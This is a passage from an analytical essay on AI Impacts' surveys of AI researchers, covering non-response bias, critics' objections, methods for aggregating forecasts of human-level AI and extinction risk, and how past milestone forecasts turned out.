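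Of those who started the 2023 survey, 95% finished it. AI Impacts works out the worst case here too. If the 5% who dropped out were the least worried people, and another 5% of the least worried had skipped the extinction question, the true median would be the answer now at the 45th percentile, which is still 5%. Dropping out is therefore not a serious problem for 2023. The same argument doesn't work for the 2022 survey, which only 73% of starters finished. If everyone who dropped out that year was less worried than everyone who finished, the true median would be around the 31st percentile of the finishers' answers, which could well be under 5%.

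For the 2023 survey, AI Impacts also looked up the demographic details of many non-respondents. Women responded at about 66% of the overall rate, and those who responded expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. This hardly affects the results, because women made up only about a tenth of the people invited. Correcting for it would raise their weight from about 6.6% to 10%, so even if their average estimate of the probability of extinction were 10 percentage points lower than men's, the overall mean would fall by only a third of a point. People who did their undergraduate degrees in Asia responded at 84% of the overall rate. They expected HLMI sooner and gave higher probabilities of extinction, so a representative sample would probably be a little more worried than the actual one.

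These checks can detect bias only where opinion correlates with sex, education or another recorded trait. They would miss it if, of two men with the same degree and the same job, only the one more worried about AI took the survey. To address this, AI Impacts looked at how much respondents had previously thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% said "a great deal". Those who answered "a little" or "very little" are unlikely to have spent a quarter of an hour on a survey in order to raise the alarm, and their median probability of extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents.

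This is good evidence that activists did not produce the 5%. It is weaker evidence about whether sceptics are missing. A researcher who finds the topic silly has probably also given it little thought. If such people avoid surveys about the future of AI, the respondents in the "very little" group will be more open to the idea than the researchers who stayed away. The vague invitation makes sceptics less likely to avoid the survey, because "the future of AI progress" covers plenty that they might want to comment on.

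Grace suggests testing this more directly by paying some people much more than $50 and seeing whether the results change. If AI Impacts chose 500 researchers at random and offered enough to get half of them to answer, the limits for that group would narrow from 5% and 95% to about 25% and 75%. More usefully, the answers of people who respond only for the larger sum would give some idea of what the usual non-respondents think.

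### The critics and Grace's replies

Some researchers declined to take part for reasons related to their opinions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions in 2023 and declined. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of the questions are written from the point of view of someone who already fears extinction, and that some require respondents to assume HLMI will be built, which not every researcher accepts. He would prefer careful analysis of particular risks and doubts that most respondents do any. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but later regretted it. He thinks the survey encourages speculation about extinction without saying how it would happen, and that such speculation distracts from urgent present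 problems.

Dietterich refused to answer, so the sample is missing a sceptic, but it does include van Erven's answers. The objection about assuming HLMI applies to the five-way question but not to the general extinction question, which is only about "future AI advances" and also had a median of 5% in 2023. Van Erven is right that neither question names a mechanism, but this did not obviously inflate the result, since the version that mentions loss of control drew slightly higher answers.

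Other critics point to the funding of AI Impacts, which has received money from Open Philanthropy and other backers of effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a leading threat to humanity's survival. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher, told Scientific American that some people in AI are uncomfortable with this focus. Grace replies that she has written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting extinction, and that her colleagues' beliefs vary more than outsiders think. In the AI Impacts FAQ she adds that such work is easy to fund, so there is little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money goes to respondents to reduce non-response bias. These replies answer the charge of rigging the questions, but not the worry that researchers who dislike the movement ignore the invitation.

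There is a little evidence on how common such refusals are. In 2024 AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link to explain themselves. Twelve people used it, and two said that, among other motives, they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research, such as advocacy for slowing AI down. Grace thinks it unlikely that as many as 10% of non-respondents refused because of their opinions, and says the effect would be small even if they did.

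Suppose that the figure is 10%, that all of these people would have given very low probabilities, and that the other non-respondents resemble the respondents. In 2023, the share giving at least 5% on the five-way question would fall from 58% to 53%, and the median would still be 5%. In 2024, the share giving at least 10% on the extinction questions would fall from 51% to about 46%, and the median would fall below 10%. Grace's claim therefore holds for the 2023 median but not for the 2024 one.

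Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she rarely answers strangers who ask her to do more work. She suspects that surveys like this one attract junior people, who get less email. She may be right, but in the 2023 survey, junior and senior respondents gave similar probabilities for an extremely bad outcome.

### Whether AI Impacts invites the right people

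Mitchell also objects that the list of venues leaves out the main conferences on AI ethics, such as FAccT, which covers fairness, accountability and transparency. When AI Impacts added four venues in 2023, the results hardly changed, since the 58% of respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML held opinions very similar to those of the full sample. But all six venues publish mainly technical work, so this similarity is little evidence of what people who study AI's effects on society think.

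Researchers in a different field may well answer differently. In a 2022 survey described by Grace and colleagues, only 36% of respondents who had published at computational linguistics conferences agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The comparison with ESPAI is loose, because someone who gives an event a 5% chance may or may not call it plausible, and only 327 of the 6,323 people in the target group took part.

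*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that surveys of technical researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about what AI can achieve, presumably because those who doubt it choose other careers. This optimism should make the forecast dates for HLMI earlier. Its effect on the risk estimates is harder to guess, since someone who expects AI to become very powerful may also expect it to be more dangerous.

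ESPAI probably also underrepresents staff at the companies that build the most capable systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. An engineer there who trains models but publishes no papers is not invited, and $50 is not much of an incentive for those who are. Some of these people have given much higher figures than the typical respondent. *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (L.A. Times, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, as putting the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%. In video interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%, and Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about half.

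None of this shows what the companies' staff think in general. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts. SMARTmania reports that, by Palisade's own account, those who agreed were mainly people with something to say, and safety teams are over-represented. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because the company pays her. In the 2023 ESPAI, the medians for respondents from industry and academia were both at least 5%, but "industry" covers far more than a few frontier laboratories.

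Adding staff from frontier AI companies would also change the totals only slightly. If they made up 5% of the survey population and all of them gave extinction at least a 10% chance, the share of respondents doing so in 2024 would rise from 51% to about 53%. Their absence matters a lot only if their opinions deserve more weight than other researchers', which depends on whether building AI makes people better at forecasting it.

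### Knowledge and worry

One might also give more weight to those who know the arguments about AI risk best. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) asked AI researchers and engineers how familiar they were with several AI safety concepts, then how far they agreed with statements such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them NeurIPS authors, and 111 answered. The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with the concepts. Field concludes that many experts dismiss the risk without having encountered the basic arguments, and that better communication should start with the concepts.

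His figures support this less well than they seem to. There were very few safety researchers, and most came from a single AI-safety fellowship. Their average score on every statement is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven people gave ratings. Their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.6 out of 5, compared with 3.3 for academics and 3.6 for people in industry.

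Field's questions about familiarity also partly measure vocabulary. One of the terms was "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AI systems with different goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. In his table, 63% of respondents had never heard of the term or had only heard of it. (The abstract gives the share who had heard of it at all as only 21%, which the table contradicts.) Yet 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI. Many respondents evidently accept something close to the idea without knowing the term for it.

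People who work on these risks full time give much higher estimates. In February 2026 the organisers of a meeting for leaders in existential risk and AI safety surveyed those due to attend, and 59 agreed to make their answers public. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. No one gave less than 5%, which was the median in the 2023 ESPAI. The question covered all causes, not only AI, and one respondent attributed most of the risk to events such as nuclear war. The group also expected AI to be able to automate more than 90% of jobs by 2033, whereas the 2024 ESPAI date for automating all jobs is 2098.

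Knowledge may produce worry, in which case 25% might be the better-informed estimate, but worry could equally lead people to acquire the knowledge. Few people make a career of reducing a risk they consider negligible, and the organisers invited people because they worked on such risks. Critics of the survey added that the guests came disproportionately from one cluster of like-minded organisations. The Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* is another example. Its estimates were already high before the event began, so the event cannot have caused that concern, although the audience may have read about the subject earlier.

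Field's own results are a reason not to infer too much from the correlation between knowing the safety literature and being worried. His most worried respondents were also slightly less familiar than others with standard machine-learning concepts. If the first correlation showed that knowing the safety literature makes people worry, the second would show that not knowing enough machine learning does too. It is more likely that, at least to some extent, people read about what they already care about.

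An experiment could separate the two explanations by randomly assigning people arguments to read. Field made a start by having respondents rate the statements before and after reading one of four short passages, three of them warnings about advanced technology and one a news article that did not mention existential risk. With at most about 28 people per passage, the study could detect only a large effect, and a few minutes' reading is not comparable to years of study. A slower but more convincing study would follow a few hundred doctoral students, starting before they first read the safety literature.

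Until someone does this, the best available comparison is within ESPAI, because AI Impacts recruited all the respondents in the same way. Even if thinking about the subject caused the whole gap between respondents who had thought a lot about it and those who had thought little, it would raise a typical researcher's estimate from 5% to 9%, far below the 25% estimate of people who work on existential risk professionally.

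## Turning thousands of answers into one number

In 2023, 1,714 people answered the HLMI question, each with three pairs of a year and a probability. To turn those 5,142 pairs into the single date of 2047, AI Impacts had to choose a type of curve to fit to each person's answers and a rule for combining the curves. It would have had to make these choices even if every researcher had replied, and some of the alternatives would have given very different dates.

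### From three answers to a curve

For each respondent, Grace and colleagues fit a gamma distribution, which gives the probability F(t) that HLMI will exist within t years of the survey:

F(t) = 1 ÷ (Γ(k) × θ^k) × ∫₀ᵗ x^(k−1) e^(−x/θ) dx

The shape k determines how slowly the probability builds up at first, and the scale θ, in years, stretches or compresses the whole curve. Γ(k) makes the total probability 100%. A computer searches for the k and θ that minimise the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the respondent's three probabilities. The aggregate forecast for any year is the plain average of all respondents' F(t) for that year.

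Suppose a respondent gives HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50, the median answers in the 2023 group that supplied years. The best-fitting gamma distribution, with a shape of about 1.6 and a scale of about 15.5 years, gives 9.4%, 50.3% and 89.5% at those points, so it hardly changes her answers.

The same curve gives HLMI a 24% chance within 10 years and a 99.4% chance within 100, although nobody asked her about either. She left a 10% chance that HLMI would take more than 50 years, and may have meant that it could take centuries or never happen. But a gamma curve always approaches 100%, and does so quickly, so nearly all of that 10% falls between years 50 and 100.

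The choice of curve matters more for respondents who supplied probabilities. Their median answers were 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20 and 50% within 40. The best-fitting gamma curve gives about 13%, 27% and 51% at those points, and reaches 90% around 110 years after the survey. The curve therefore gives these respondents a forecast for the 2130s, although their answers covered no date after 2063.

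### Adamczewski's reanalysis

Tom Adamczewski reanalyzed the 2023 answers using other methods in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024). He also rewrote the code. The earlier analysis relied on files that someone had to run by hand in an undocumented order, so outsiders could not easily check it. AI Impacts published his report and recommended it in *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

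He made four changes, and rated his confidence that each was an improvement.

| Change | Effect | His confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Curves that match all three answers, instead of gamma curves | Minimal effect on the dates | High |
| Median of the curves, instead of the mean | Large effect on the dates | Very low |
| HLMI and FAOL answers combined | Large effect on how readers understand the result | Moderate |
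| Range of individual forecasts shown on the chart | Large effect on how readers understand the result | Very high |

Adamczewski objects that the gamma distribution has only two adjustable numbers, so it can match two of a respondent's answers exactly but usually not all three. He found that when the curve fits badly, it tends to match two answers well and miss the third by a long way. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%, which shrank the chance of a longer wait from 10% to about 0.02%. This happens because the fitting method treats a gap of five percentage points as equally bad near 50% and near 99%, though it represents a much larger difference in belief near 99%. He estimates that the method fits more than 15% of respondents extremely poorly.

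Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three points. He developed these himself and keeps the mathematics proprietary, but he has published the fitted curves. His interest in the product is less of a concern because the aggregate forecast barely changed. That is probably because most of the original fits were acceptable, though he says he doesn't fully understand why the bad ones matter so little.

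The next table gives the years in which each version of the 2023 forecast reaches 20%, 50% and 80%. (Adamczewski's figure of 2110 for the original FAOL forecast is six years earlier than the published 2116.)

| Version | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: HLMI, gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Original: FAOL, gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Adamczewski: both questions, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

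He does not give separate dates for each change, but he reports that when he kept the two questions apart and used his own curves and the median, the 50% years were very similar to the original ones. Almost all of the move from 2047 to 2073 must therefore come from adding the FAOL answers.

The switch from mean to median mainly affects the two ends of the forecast. Suppose a quarter of respondents give FAOL almost no chance by some distant year and all the others are certain of it. The mean is then about 75%, while the median is 100%. The mean cannot reach 80% until some of the doubters' curves rise, which is why the original FAOL forecast takes until 2843 to get there. In the early decades, the mean is instead well above the median, because most respondents give FAOL almost no chance by 2040 and a few give it a high chance.

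The median makes the group look more certain than the mean does. Adamczewski's combined forecast, which uses the median, takes 55 years to go from 20% to 80%, compared with 79 years for the original HLMI forecast, even though the combined forecast includes the much later and more scattered FAOL answers. He had no strong reason to prefer the median, but chose it because taking the median probability for each year gives the same curve as taking the median year for each probability. Means do not have this property, and averaging the years does not work at all. Among the people who gave a year by which FAOL would have a 50% chance, the median answer was 70 years away and the mean was 784,000 years away, because the mean depends almost entirely on a few enormous answers.

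He defends combining HLMI and FAOL on practical grounds. He looked at the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 survey. Six gave a date only for HLMI, one gave dates for both, and the rest gave neither. A single figure would make it harder for readers to pick the date they prefer. He also points out that AI Impacts combines answers from people who were asked for years with answers from people who were asked for probabilities, so a strict rule against merging different wordings would rule out AI Impacts' own forecasts.

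This is a fair point about consistency, but 2073 is a compromise between two questions and depends on how they are weighted. Only 774 people answered the FAOL question, so Adamczewski resampled their answers to give the two questions equal weight. Equal weights are a sensible default when nobody knows which question respondents understood better, but they are not evidence that the truth lies halfway. AI Impacts planned to use his code for later rounds, but Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) still gives separate HLMI and FAOL dates for the 2024 results.

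### Three ways to combine five answers

The catastrophe questions need no curve, since each respondent gives a single probability, but someone still has to combine the answers. Suppose five researchers answer 1%, 2%, 10%, 25% and 80%. The mean is 23.6% and the median is 10%. A third rule, the geometric mean of odds, converts each probability p into odds of p ÷ (1 − p), multiplies the five odds together and takes the fifth root:

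(1/99 × 2/98 × 10/90 × 25/75 × 80/20)^(1/5) ≈ 0.125

Odds of 0.125 to 1 are a probability of 0.125 ÷ 1.125, or about 11.1%. The table shows what happens to each result when one of the five researchers changes her answer.

| Answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 2%, 10%, 25%, 80% | 23.6% | 10% | 11.1% |
| 80% becomes 99% | 27.4% | 10% | 19.2% |
| 10% becomes 5% | 22.6% | 5% | 9.7% |
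| 1% becomes 0.01% | 23.4% | 10% | 4.7% |
| 1% becomes 0% | 23.4% | 10% | 0% |

The mean depends mostly on the high answers. The 80% answer contributes 16 of the 23.6 percentage points, while lowering the 1% answer a hundredfold would hardly change the result. The mean is still the natural choice for an official who thinks each of the five researchers is equally likely to be right and wants to multiply a probability by the size of the loss. Calculating the expected loss separately for each researcher and averaging the five results would give her the same figure.

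Extreme answers cannot distort the median, since only the middle answer counts. For the same reason, the median halves if the middle researcher lowers her answer from 10% to 5%, even if the other four keep theirs.

The geometric mean of odds responds to proportional changes, so lowering one answer from 1% to 0.01% reduces the combined odds by about the same factor as raising it from 1% to 50% increases them. This gives more weight to confident answers in either direction, which makes sense only if the confidence is justified. Adamczewski notes that very extreme forecasts may be overconfident.

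For someone who wants a prior, the geometric mean of odds has one clear advantage: it fits the rule for updating on evidence. If all five researchers see evidence that doubles their odds, the pooled odds double too. The mean of their answers, however, rises from 23.6% to 30.6%, while an official who starts from 23.6% and doubles the odds herself gets 38.2%. With the mean, the official's final figure depends on whether the researchers saw the evidence before or after she combined their answers.

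### Answers of zero

A single answer of 0% reduces the geometric mean of odds to zero, unless someone else answers 100%, which makes the result undefined. This was a practical problem in the 2023 survey, where the median answer was 0% among respondents asked for the chance of FAOL within ten years. Even when answers were less extreme, the curves fitted to them often came so close to 0% or 100% that a computer could not distinguish them from those values. Adamczewski concluded that he could not apply the rule directly.

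An analyst can avoid the problem by raising every answer below a chosen floor to that floor, and lowering answers near 100% to a matching ceiling. But the result depends heavily on the floor. If the lowest of the five researchers says 0%, the pooled figure is 11.1% with a floor of 1%, 7.3% with a floor of 0.1% and 4.7% with a floor of 0.01%. In a large survey each answer counts for less, but a large number of zeros still matters. If one respondent in ten answered 0%, lowering the floor from 1% to 0.01% would cut the pooled odds by 37%.

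The right floor depends on what people mean by 0%. Someone who literally meant 0% could never change her mind, since no evidence can raise odds of zero. Most respondents who enter 0% presumably mean "too small to bother with", which could be one in a thousand or one in a billion.

The mean avoids this difficulty only because it treats all small probabilities as nearly the same. Adamczewski tried several floors on the forecasts for HLMI and FAOL, and found that the geometric mean of odds roughly matched the mean when he raised everything below 10% to 10% and lowered everything above 90% to 90%. With those limits, the geometric mean of odds for the five invented answers is 22.1%, close to their mean of 23.6%. He considers the limits far too drastic, since the survey asks people for the years in which the probability reaches 10% and 90%. They would be even more drastic for the extinction question,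 because they would erase every difference among the half of respondents who answered 5% or less in 2023.

### Why the 2024 mean is nearly double the median

In 2024, the general extinction question had a mean of 18.3% and a median of 10%. The mean is higher because answers can be as much as 90 points above the median but no more than 10 points below it.

The quartiles in Hanania's chart show how much the mean depends on the most worried respondents. A quarter of respondents gave 1% or less, a quarter between 1% and 10%, and a quarter between 10% and 25%. Even if everyone in these three groups had given the highest answer in their range, they would have contributed only 9 points to the mean. Portfolio reports a mean of 18.2% across the three versions of the extinction question, so the top quarter contributed at least 9.2 points, which requires an average answer of at least 37%. Their average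 would be about 62% if the other groups gave the lowest answers in their ranges. The most worried quarter of respondents therefore contributed between about 50% and 85% of the mean.

In 2023, the mean answer to the general question was more than three times the median. In 2024, it was less than twice the median, almost entirely because the median doubled. The smaller ratio doesn't show that researchers' views had moved closer together.

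### Shared errors and wide disagreement

Averaging improves a forecast when people make different mistakes, because answers that are too high offset answers that are too low. If errors were independent, the average of 1,500 answers would typically be almost 40 times closer to the truth than a single answer. But AI researchers read the same papers and news. If the correlation between two people's errors were 0.2, the average of all 1,500 answers would be no more accurate than the average of five independent ones, and surveying another 10,000 people would make almost no difference.

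The errors researchers are likely to share could make their dates too early or too late. If the field mainly attracts optimists about AI, researchers' dates will tend to be too early. But in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had underestimated it. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated it even more, so averaging the experts' forecasts with either group's would have made them less accurate. An analyst correcting the survey's dates for shared error would not know from this whether to move them earlier or later, particularly as a record over 18 months may not apply to forecasts over several decades.

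Disagreement is a separate problem. In Adamczewski's combined forecast, the median probability of full automation by 2048 is 20%, but a quarter of respondents' curves are below 1% and another quarter are above 60%. For 2103, the median is 80% and the middle half runs from 25% to 100%. Some of this spread comes from wording, since respondents answered different versions of the question. Adamczewski suggests a purist might call expert opinion unstable or undefined instead of saying the experts disagree.

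The usual charts make the disagreement easy to miss. Grace and colleagues draw a 95% confidence band around the average curve, which shows how precisely the survey measured that average. The band narrowed in 2023 because more people took part, and the researchers warn against reading this as a sign that respondents had converged. A band wide enough to contain 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole chart. Adamczewski recommends giving the range of opinion with every headline figure, and quoting the 20% and 80% years instead of the 50% year. His advice matters most for FAOL. The average curve reaches 50% shortly after 2100, but for 2100 itself he found one large cluster of respondents near 0% and another near 100%.

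## How past survey forecasts turned out

If researchers cannot forecast AI, no way of combining their answers helps much. The most direct way to check whether they can is to compare old forecasts with what happened. Two sets of forecasts are old enough: the dates for human-level AI that people have published since 1950, and the dates that ESPAI respondents gave for narrower tasks.

### Published dates since 1950

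Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, analysed 257 predictions that two researchers at the Singularity Institute, a group concerned with advanced AI, had found in the literature. Ninety-five of them gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint of a range, or the median where a source reported many people's opinions. A poll of dozens of scientists therefore counted the same as one journalist's guess.

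Armstrong and Sotala saw no difference between the 62 predictions they labelled expert and the 33 they labelled non-expert. Of the expert predictions, 34% put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, compared with 39% of the non-expert ones. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed followed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that there was no sign that expertise improved predictions on this question. They had expected this because experts tend to judge well when they soon learn whether they were right, and people who forecast human-level AI don't get that feedback.

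The comparison between experts and others was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the public dataset does not classify people as experts. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column about the method behind each prediction. Its 62 "expert authority" entries were predictions that relied on expert intuition without further reasons. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec appear in both groups because they gave reasons for only some of their predictions. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong regrouped the predictions by the kind of person who made them.

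| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in artificial general intelligence (AGI) | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

AGI researchers' forecasts clearly differ from those of other AI researchers, although Armstrong warns that the data are very sparse. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* puts the typical AGI researcher's forecast about two decades earlier than that of the typical AI researcher in other areas. As with worry about AI risk, either self-selection or greater knowledge could explain the gap.

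The data also don't measure anyone's accuracy. Human-level AI had not arrived by 2012, so a dated prediction could only have failed or still be open, and only those with early dates could have failed. The data are more useful as evidence of how people choose a date. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* reports that, apart from the very oldest, predictions made earlier and later put human-level AI a similar number of years ahead. This is weak evidence that forecasters were not responding much to progress in the field.

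### Scoring the 2016 milestones

The 2016 ESPAI allows a better test, because AI Impacts also asked about 32 narrow tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. Some of these questions went to as few as 24 people. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could, in less than a year, build a system to do it, whether or not the laboratory chose to.

Levermore (2023), of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, checked the milestones in February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. Because the definition gives laboratories a year to achieve a milestone, he scored the forecasts for the first five and a half years. He used only the median answers of respondents who gave years, because the others gave probabilities only for 2026 or later. He judged the outcomes himself and published his reasons. By his count, laboratories had publicly achieved 10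 of the 32 milestones, compared with about 9 implied by the forecasts.

| Chance that respondents gave | Milestones | Met |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 4 | 0 |
| 10% to 49% | 20 | 6 |
| 50% to 89% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 1 |

Levermore found that AI had progressed faster than respondents expected at generating text and code, and more slowly at games and robotics. Nobody had met four of the milestones that respondents gave at least a 50% chance: beating the best players at StarCraft and at Angry Birds, learning Atari games in 20 minutes, and folding laundry. The laundry forecast may have been a real mistake. The Angry Birds milestone may remain unmet mainly because no leading laboratory has seriously tried, in which case the task might have been feasible all along.

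The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, and choosing at random among 10%, 50% and 90% would have scored about 0.36. When Levermore multiplied the respondents' forecast times by 1.5, the score worsened to 0.27, and when he multiplied them by two-thirds, it worsened to 0.29. He takes this as a sign that their overall sense of pace was about right. However, his rounding exaggerates how much later dates worsen the score. Thirteen milestones had a 10% date exactly five years away, just inside his window, so even a small delay pushes all thirteen outside it.

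A flat forecast is a tougher baseline. Giving every milestone a 30% chance would have scored 0.215, almost the same as the researchers' forecasts. Choosing 30% would have required a correct guess about the overall pace of progress, and the researchers deserve credit for getting that right. They also had some idea of which tasks would come first, since randomly shuffling their forecasts among the milestones would give an average score of about 0.27. But their knowledge of individual tasks gave them almost no advantage over the flat 30% forecast when scored with Levermore's rounding, which he thinks made their score 5% to 10% worse.

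The score also depends heavily on a few rulings. Readers challenged several of them in the discussion under Levermore's post, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. He changed two, ruling that AI had not beaten the best StarCraft players and that it could explain its moves in games, which raised the score from about 0.19 to 0.21. He had also ruled that AI could not yet write a high-scoring high-school history essay, and reversing that ruling would raise the score to 0.24. An earlier post, *Atari early*, had treated an Atari forecast for 2026 as already resolved, while Levermore counted every Atari milestone as unmet. Counting both the essay and that Atari milestone as met would raise the score to 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time.

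Other objections would improve the score. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts argued that language models should not count as having met the milestone for writing Python code. The question was about a system given only a specification and some examples of a sorting method, whereas language models have seen such code in training. Counting that milestone as unmet would bring the score back to 0.19. With a range of 0.19 to 0.26, "fairly good" is a generous description of the result, though the forecasts were clearly better than random guesses.

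### The 2022 answers

In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the writer Scott Alexander graded the same forecasts and was at first even more impressed. By his count, respondents had predicted six milestones too early and six too late, and only Angry Birds fell outside the range they were 90% sure of. Then he looked at the 2022 survey, in which AI Impacts had repeated all 32 questions word for word, including those about tasks that AI could already do.

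Nine milestones had been met by the time he wrote, all before the dates the 2022 respondents gave. For eight of them, respondents had put the chance of this happening so early below 10%. For example, the AI system Pluribus had beaten leading poker players in 2019, but the 2022 respondents expected AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027. ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey closed, and Alexander's judges ruled that it met five more milestones, which respondents had put four to ten years away. A commenter on Levermore's post, apparently Alexander since others call him Scott, called the new round "total garbage" and suspected that the 2016 respondents had just been lucky.

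Some of this criticism is too harsh. None of the 2022 dates had passed when Alexander graded them, so any milestone already met had to be early. The five ChatGPT milestones were also met at the same time, which makes them more like one large surprise than five. Respondents may also have assumed that the questions covered only tasks AI had not yet done, although a few did answer zero.

Even so, the ChatGPT answers look worse given the definition of "feasible", which allows laboratories up to a year to build the system. The right answer in the summer of 2022 was therefore zero years. Alexander also found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which respondents expected AI to master the tasks and the order in which it did.

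His explanation is that many respondents choose a number of years that sounds reasonable for an easy or a hard problem, whatever the year of the survey. The medians support this, since 15 of the 32 were exactly ten years in 2016 and 16 were exactly five years in 2022. Between the two surveys, the dates moved later by a median of three years, compared with six if people had always given the same number of years and zero if they had kept their original dates. Forecasts made this way can score well in one period and terribly in the next, depending on when the tasks are solved.

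### Individual milestones up to 2026

For all but the last two milestones, the date below is the one by which the median respondent gave the milestone a 50% chance. The last two were new in 2023, and their dates come from the aggregate forecast of Grace and colleagues.

| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | – | Met in 2019, by Alexander's count |
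| Write simple Python code | 2026 | 2025 | – | Met in 2021, by Alexander's count |
| Match the best Putnam competitors | 2051 | 2027 | – | Probably met in 2025 |
| Build a payment site from scratch | – | – | by 2028 | Probably met by 2026 |
| Fine-tune a language model unaided | – | – | by 2028 | Probably met by 2026 |

The 2022 survey came closer than the 2016 survey on the Putnam competition, a hard mathematics exam for North American undergraduates, which is the reverse of the usual result. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best student scored 90. DeepSeek ran the test itself, on problems that had been public for almost a year. If the result counts, AI reached this milestone 26 years before the date forecast in the 2016 survey, and about six years before 2031, the year by which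 respondents had given it only a 10% chance. The date forecast in the 2022 survey was only about two years too late. But respondents in 2022 also gave 2027 for poker, which AI had already mastered, so their closer forecast for the Putnam is not much evidence of insight into mathematics.

The best evidence on the payment site and on fine-tuning (training an existing model further for a particular purpose) is indirect. The non-profit METR measures how long skilled people take to do the software tasks that AI systems can complete. On 20 April 2026, the longest tasks any system completed 80% of the time took people about 1.5 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. In May, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of at least 16 hours about half the time.

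An experienced engineer might need a day or two to build a simple payment site or do a fine-tuning run. Both milestones were therefore probably feasible by then, especially since the definition allows a leading laboratory a year of further work. The forecast would not be wrong if they arrived in 2026, because something with at least a 50% chance of happening by 2028 could easily happen two years sooner.

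Scoring the 2016 answers again would be more informative than any of these examples. For 28 of the 32 milestones, the 50% date was no more than ten years after the survey, and all of those dates have now passed. The answers from the group that gave probabilities for 2026 can also be scored. That group gave a 27.5% chance of a hit song within ten years, while the other group put the 50% date at ten years. Scoring both groups' answers would show which form of the question produced better forecasts.

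### The revision test

The HLMI forecast itself has not resolved, but its history offers another test. A consistent forecaster cannot expect to change her mind in a particular direction. Suppose she thinks there is a 25% chance of a breakthrough next year that would raise her probability of HLMI by 2050 to 70%, and that without it she would say 30%. Her probability today should be

0.25 × 70% + 0.75 × 30% = 40%

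Next year she will either raise her forecast by 30 points or lower it by 10, but these changes average to zero when weighted by their probabilities. If she expected her forecast to end up higher on average, she would already have a reason to raise it.

The HLMI date has moved earlier in every round, as it would if researchers under-reacted to news. If the progress of 2022 and 2023 justified moving the date 17 years earlier, and researchers moved it by 12 at first and by the other five a year later, anyone who knew that they under-react could have predicted the second move. The pattern is slightly more suspicious because each year that ends without HLMI rules out the earliest dates and should push the forecast a little later.

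However, four rounds provide only three revisions, and a fair coin lands the same way three times in a row a quarter of the time. The first revision was also only two years. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the second, since Grace and colleagues found the difference highly significant among respondents who supplied years. But AI may have surprised people several times in a row, and a forecaster who reacted fully to each surprise would also have moved her date earlier each time.

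The bigger obstacle is that the zero-revision rule applies to one person's beliefs. Only about 45 of the roughly 740 respondents in 2022 had also taken part in 2016, and the later rounds recruited from more venues. If the success of language models attracted newcomers who expect rapid progress, the average date would move earlier even if nobody changed their mind. The 49 people whom Zhang and colleagues questioned twice are too few to settle whether this happened.

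Other ESPAI forecasts don't show steady movement either. The forecast date for FAOL moved later, then earlier. Of 18 narrower tasks that Grace and colleagues compared with the 2016 survey, 15 had later dates in the newer rounds. Under-reaction is still a plausible explanation for the HLMI forecasts since 2022. AI Impacts could test it by asking the same few hundred people every year for the probability of HLMI by a fixed date, such as 2040.

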